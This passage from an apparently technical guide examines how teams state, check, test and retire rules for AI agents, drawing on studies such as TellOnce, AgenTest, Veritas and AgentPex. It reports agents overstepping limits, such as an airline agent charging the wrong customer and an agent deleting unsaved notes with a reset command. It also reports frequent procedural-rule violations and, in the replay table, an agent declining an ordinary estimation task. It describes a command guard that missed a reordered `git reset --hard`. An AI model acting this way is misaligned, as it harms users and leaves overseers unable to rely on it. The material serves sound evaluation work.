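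The method depends on failures becoming visible, because the engineer accepted any work that showed no sign of failure. Some documents passed the accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning, and he could respond only because users complained. Nobody measured how many defects remained or compared this way of working with reading the code. So the study shows that one expert could build and run a large system this way, but not how good the system is. The engineer later applied his rules from the start on two smaller projects, which made faster initial progress, but new types of failure appeared there too.

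### Stating the rule

The rule "Never discount gift cards" doesn't specify whether a gift card counts towards the £40 threshold. Suppose a customer buys a £30 jumper and a £20 gift card. The customer pays £47 if the gift card counts, because the jumper then gets its discount, and £50 if it doesn't. The developer can't work out which is right, and the manager may never have thought about it.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this step for corrections that users give in conversation. Their system uses a language model to decide whether a correction should outlast the current task, and then to extract the required behaviour with its scope, conditions and exceptions. A request to add no dependencies becomes a lasting rule if the user says it applies to "this project", but not if it is "for this refactor only". Each rule needs support from the user's exact words.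 The system also compares each new rule with the existing ones, so that when a user changes their mind, the new rule replaces the old one instead of contradicting it.

In a test with 192 instructions, TellOnce stored none of the 48 that applied to a single task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It faithfully captured 105 (87.5%) of the 120 that it should have kept. It therefore lost or distorted about one lasting instruction in eight before anyone had written a check for it, so it's worth showing the stated rule to the person who made the correction.

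Both methods depend on somebody complaining first. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for rules nobody has stated. In its example, Alice asks an airline's customer-service agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's credit card, because its instructions require it to identify the user but not to check that the user owns the reservation.

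Their system, AgenTest, has a language model collect rules from the agent's instructions, from the definitions of its tools and from the model's general knowledge of the business. It then rewrites each rule in a form that a test can follow:

- Given that a reservation belongs to Bob,
- when Alice asks to change it,
- then the agent must not make the change.

Some of the rules a model guesses don't fit the business. For example, it may propose that passengers must be "eligible" to fly, although the airline's data has no concept of eligibility. AgenTest drops a guessed rule if nothing in the agent's instructions, data or tools defines its terms, because no test could show that the rule had been violated.

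This left 551 rules for three customer-service agents. The agents violated 89 of them when running on one model and 121 on another. About 60% of the runs with a violation left no sign of it in the final data, so a check of that data alone would have missed them. The study didn't include coding agents, but the approach would suit the shop, where a model might propose the gift-card rule for the manager to confirm.

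Teams can also look up rules. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, and had it write programs that judge other agents' work. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a bank, agreement between these programs' verdicts and those of the benchmark's own scoring programs was 0.79 with the library and 0.47 without it. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

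The rules prevented false alarms as well as misses. In one task, a program written without the library rejected a correct booking that included a free bag. With the library, the agent found the rule that linked free bags to membership, and its program accepted the booking.

A typical team would probably gain less, because the library matched these tasks unusually well. Its 698 banking entries are the titles of the benchmark's own policy documents, and its 77 airline entries come from other tasks in the same benchmark. The library also wasn't used on the programming tasks, where the judging program had access only to the finished code.

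### Choosing how to check it

Once a rule is clear, TellOnce gives it one of four outcomes. The examples here are from the shop:

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | A program can compute whether the agent complied | Every summary of a change must include the ticket number |
| AI check | Somebody has to interpret the result | Comments must still explain why a workaround exists |
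| Guidance only | The rule is clear, but no reliable check is available | Consider the simplest solution before choosing another |
| Inactive | The meaning is unclear | "Do it properly this time" |

The agent sees rules in the first three rows but not inactive ones, since an ambiguous rule could do more harm than good.

TellOnce's own program checks can only require certain fields in a reply, enforce a word limit or compare a value with a fixed one, and they only work for rules without conditions or exceptions. A developer can write other checks, such as an ordinary test for the gift-card rule.

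Many rules can't be checked from what the system observes. Zhou and colleagues used 31 rules to test how well TellOnce chooses which ones to turn into checks. It correctly wrote no checks for the 19 rules that couldn't be judged from the available evidence. For the other 12, it produced 8 checks that passed validation. A team with different rules could get very different proportions, but it shouldn't expect every clear rule to become a check.

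Veritas handles missing evidence in a similar way. Before the agent writes a judging program, it gets a list of the evidence that program will have. If nothing on the list could show whether a requirement was met, the agent has to declare it unchecked. Suppose the shop's ticket also requires the developer to phone the warehouse before the release. No file records the call, so the program can't justify reporting "all requirements met". It should report "phone call unchecked" so that somebody can ask whether the call was made.

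*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) proposes that harnesses sort checkable rules into those a machine can decide and those that need judgement, and send each kind to the right mechanism.

Results from their own system, AgentPex, show why the separation is useful. AgentPex extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has language models judge whether the agent followed them. It examined 58 customer-service conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, had reached the right outcome, and found that the agent had broken a procedural rule in 48. Across all of Claude's conversations, the most common violation was sending text to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which AgentPex found 449 times. A few lines of code could detect this exactly by checking whether a message contains both. AgentPex instead relied on language models, and evaluating each conversation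 took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, though it cost only about 2 cents.

Sharma and colleagues also warn that developers will start ignoring a system that reports every overly polite phrase alongside every security problem. An expert who states a rule should therefore say how much a violation matters.

Running a check improves an agent's compliance more than repeating the rule does, as the ContextCov results also suggested, but agents still don't always comply. In an experiment on 29 preferences from one developer's past corrections, Zhou and colleagues found that six models complied 31.6% of the time without the rules, 54.0% when given the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% when the system also checked explicit criteria for the rules.

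### Trying the check on known cases

A new check needs at least one case that it should accept, one that it should reject and one where it shouldn't apply. TellOnce generates three to nine such cases for each check. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and the check becomes active only if all the labels agree and the check gets every case right.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to preserve comments that explain workarounds. The original comment says that the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The check should then behave as follows:

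| What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|
| Reworded the comment but kept the reason | Satisfied |
| Kept the retry but deleted the reason | Violated |
| Edited a file in another project | Not applicable |
| Edited the file, but the system didn't record the original comment | Unknown |

An "unknown" result doesn't count as compliance, but it doesn't block the agent either. A team should count these results separately, because a check that mostly returns "unknown" provides little protection.

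For the gift-card rule, the developer can use the code that caused the problem:

| Basket | Right price | Price from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| £50 jumper | £45 | £45 |
| £50 jumper and £20 gift card | £65 | £63 |
| £30 jumper and £20 gift card | £47 or £50, as the manager decides | £45 |

The faulty code has to fail on the last two baskets, and the corrected code has to pass on all three. The £50 jumper matters because a careless fix might remove the discount altogether.

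Useful test cases also include harmless ones that resemble a violation and violations written in an unusual way. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, describes a guard that looked for destructive commands by searching for their text. It blocked a documentation edit that merely quoted one, and it missed `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved work, when another option came between `git` and `reset`. One test case for each problem would have revealed both.

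Some fixes cause problems that testing the rule alone would not reveal. To stop agents from editing outdated files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a program that fetched the latest versions every few minutes. It sometimes fetched them while an agent was working, and the updates conflicted with the agent's changes. A new check or fix should therefore run alongside ordinary work for a while before the team relies on it.

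### New mistakes after every check

The guard belonged to a personal repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied for six weeks. It held job applications, language notes and administrative deadlines instead of a software product, but three coding agents edited it every day under a shared set of rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures. Code such as hooks and automated checks fixed 38 of them, and new or edited written rules fixed 23. The other 57 led only to a correction of the affected document or record.

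The largest group, with 48 failures, was stale documentation, meaning statements that had become wrong because something else had changed. Each new check dealt with one form of it, and another form appeared within one to nine days:

| Date | New check | What turned up next |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Files that must change together | Wrong counts of skills and scripts |
| 3 October | Counts | References to scripts that had been renamed or removed |
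| 9 October | Retired script names | 38 more stale statements, found by two audits on 14 October |

The checks worked on the patterns they were written for. But a repository contains many statements about its other files, and any change can make some of them wrong. The size of the group also depends on how thoroughly Hassanzadeh Aliabadi searched, since 35 of the 48 failures came from that one day of audits.

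Davis and colleagues would call repeated staleness a structural failure, and adding another control may not be the best response. If a document says that the project has 11 skills, a check can compare that number with the files. But it would be simpler to delete the number or have a program generate it, so that it can't go out of date.

An AI audit can search for stale statements that no check covers. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested one on a copy of the repository with 47 known errors. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of them on average, and three audits together found 63.8%. In every audit, at least 93% of the reported problems were real. So the audit was a good way to find new errors to fix, but a clean report didn't mean the documentation was correct.

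The same audits found 80% of the 20 errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted for comparison. A team that tested its audit only on planted errors would have overestimated its accuracy, as with Liu's linter. Across all the models tested, the audits caught every planted mismatch between schedules, where two files contradicted each other, but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does.

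### Retiring rules

Rules accumulate because each failure gives people a reason to add one, and nothing prompts them to remove any. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the written rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut them to 11,877 words, but three weeks later they had grown to 15,122.

Unneeded rules make the useful ones harder to find. TellOnce selected 93% of the rules relevant to a task when its library held 47 rules, but 80% when it held 497. With the larger library, more of the rules it selected were irrelevant.

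A team can find out whether an agent still needs a rule by repeating the task that led to it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five past failures. For each one, he made two copies of the repository as it had been at the time, one with the fix and one without, and ran the original task three times in each with Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with it |
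|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts after adding a skill | Automated check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that had since been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a long dash in a cover letter | Automated check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleted unsaved notes with a reset command | Guard on commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

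Of the middle three rows, only the reversed decision tested whether a written rule was still necessary, so the rows don't show that the team can drop all three fixes. The instructions banned long dashes in both copies, so that replay tested only the automated check. The agent never tried the reset command, which gives little evidence of what would happen if it did. The original failures also involved other models, so the agent may have avoided them for reasons unrelated to recent progress.

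Three runs are also too few. If the agent still quoted an outdated decision in 30% of runs, three runs in a row would be clean about a third of the time. All 30 runs cost about $3.55 and took ten minutes, so more runs would be practical. Thirty clean runs of a single task would make a failure rate above 10% unlikely.

A rule that doesn't work may also be worth removing. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did attempt the time estimates, but it overestimated in two of three runs both with and without the rule.

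Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again. Written rules are the best ones to retest first, because the agent has to read them. The team should keep a guard against deleting the customer database even if the agent hasn't attempted a deletion for a year, because the guard adds almost no overhead until it is triggered and blocking one deletion would justify it.

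Replays can't show whether the business still wants a rule. If the shop decides to discount gift cards at Christmas, the test will reject correct code. Somebody at the shop has to know the test exists and tell a developer to change it.

### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check saves time depends on how often it catches something and how much attention it needs:

payback in months = time to write ÷ (time saved per month − upkeep per month)

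Suppose a check takes two hours to write and prevents three failures a month, each of which would have taken 40 minutes to find and repair. That saves 120 minutes a month. Upkeep and false alarms take 30 minutes a month, which leaves a net saving of 90 minutes. The time saved therefore equals the time spent writing the check after 120/90, or about 1.3 months.

These figures are only illustrative, and small changes to them can reverse the result:

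| Situation | Saved per month | Net of upkeep | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar failures a month | 120 min | 90 min | 1.3 months |
| Three varied failures a month, of which the check catches one | 40 min | 10 min | 12 months |
| One failure every three months | 13 min | −17 min | Never |
| One failure every six months that takes 20 hours to repair | 200 min | 170 min | 0.7 months on average |

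If each failure takes 40 minutes, the check has to catch one about every 40 days to save as much time as its upkeep takes. Stale documentation is typical of failures that take many forms. It came up often in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, but each check caught only one form of it.

If an agent writes the check and the expert needs only 30 minutes to state the rule and look over the test cases, the check in the top row makes up for the time spent on it in about ten days. A check for the rare failure still never does, because upkeep alone takes more time than the check saves.

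Upkeep is therefore the most important thing to reduce, and it can take much less than 30 minutes. At 30 minutes a month each, the 577 analyses in the project that Davis and colleagues describe would have needed nearly 290 hours a month, which is too much for one engineer. Most of the analyses must have needed very little of his attention, perhaps because agents dealt with the alarms themselves.

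The calculation leaves out harm to anyone except the developers. A wrong price may take 40 minutes to repair but annoy hundreds of customers, which can justify a check that takes more working time than it saves. The calculation also requires knowing how often the failure would occur, which the team usually has to guess at first. If the harness logs each change the check rejects and whether the rejection was correct, the team can redo the calculation after a few months with its own numbers.
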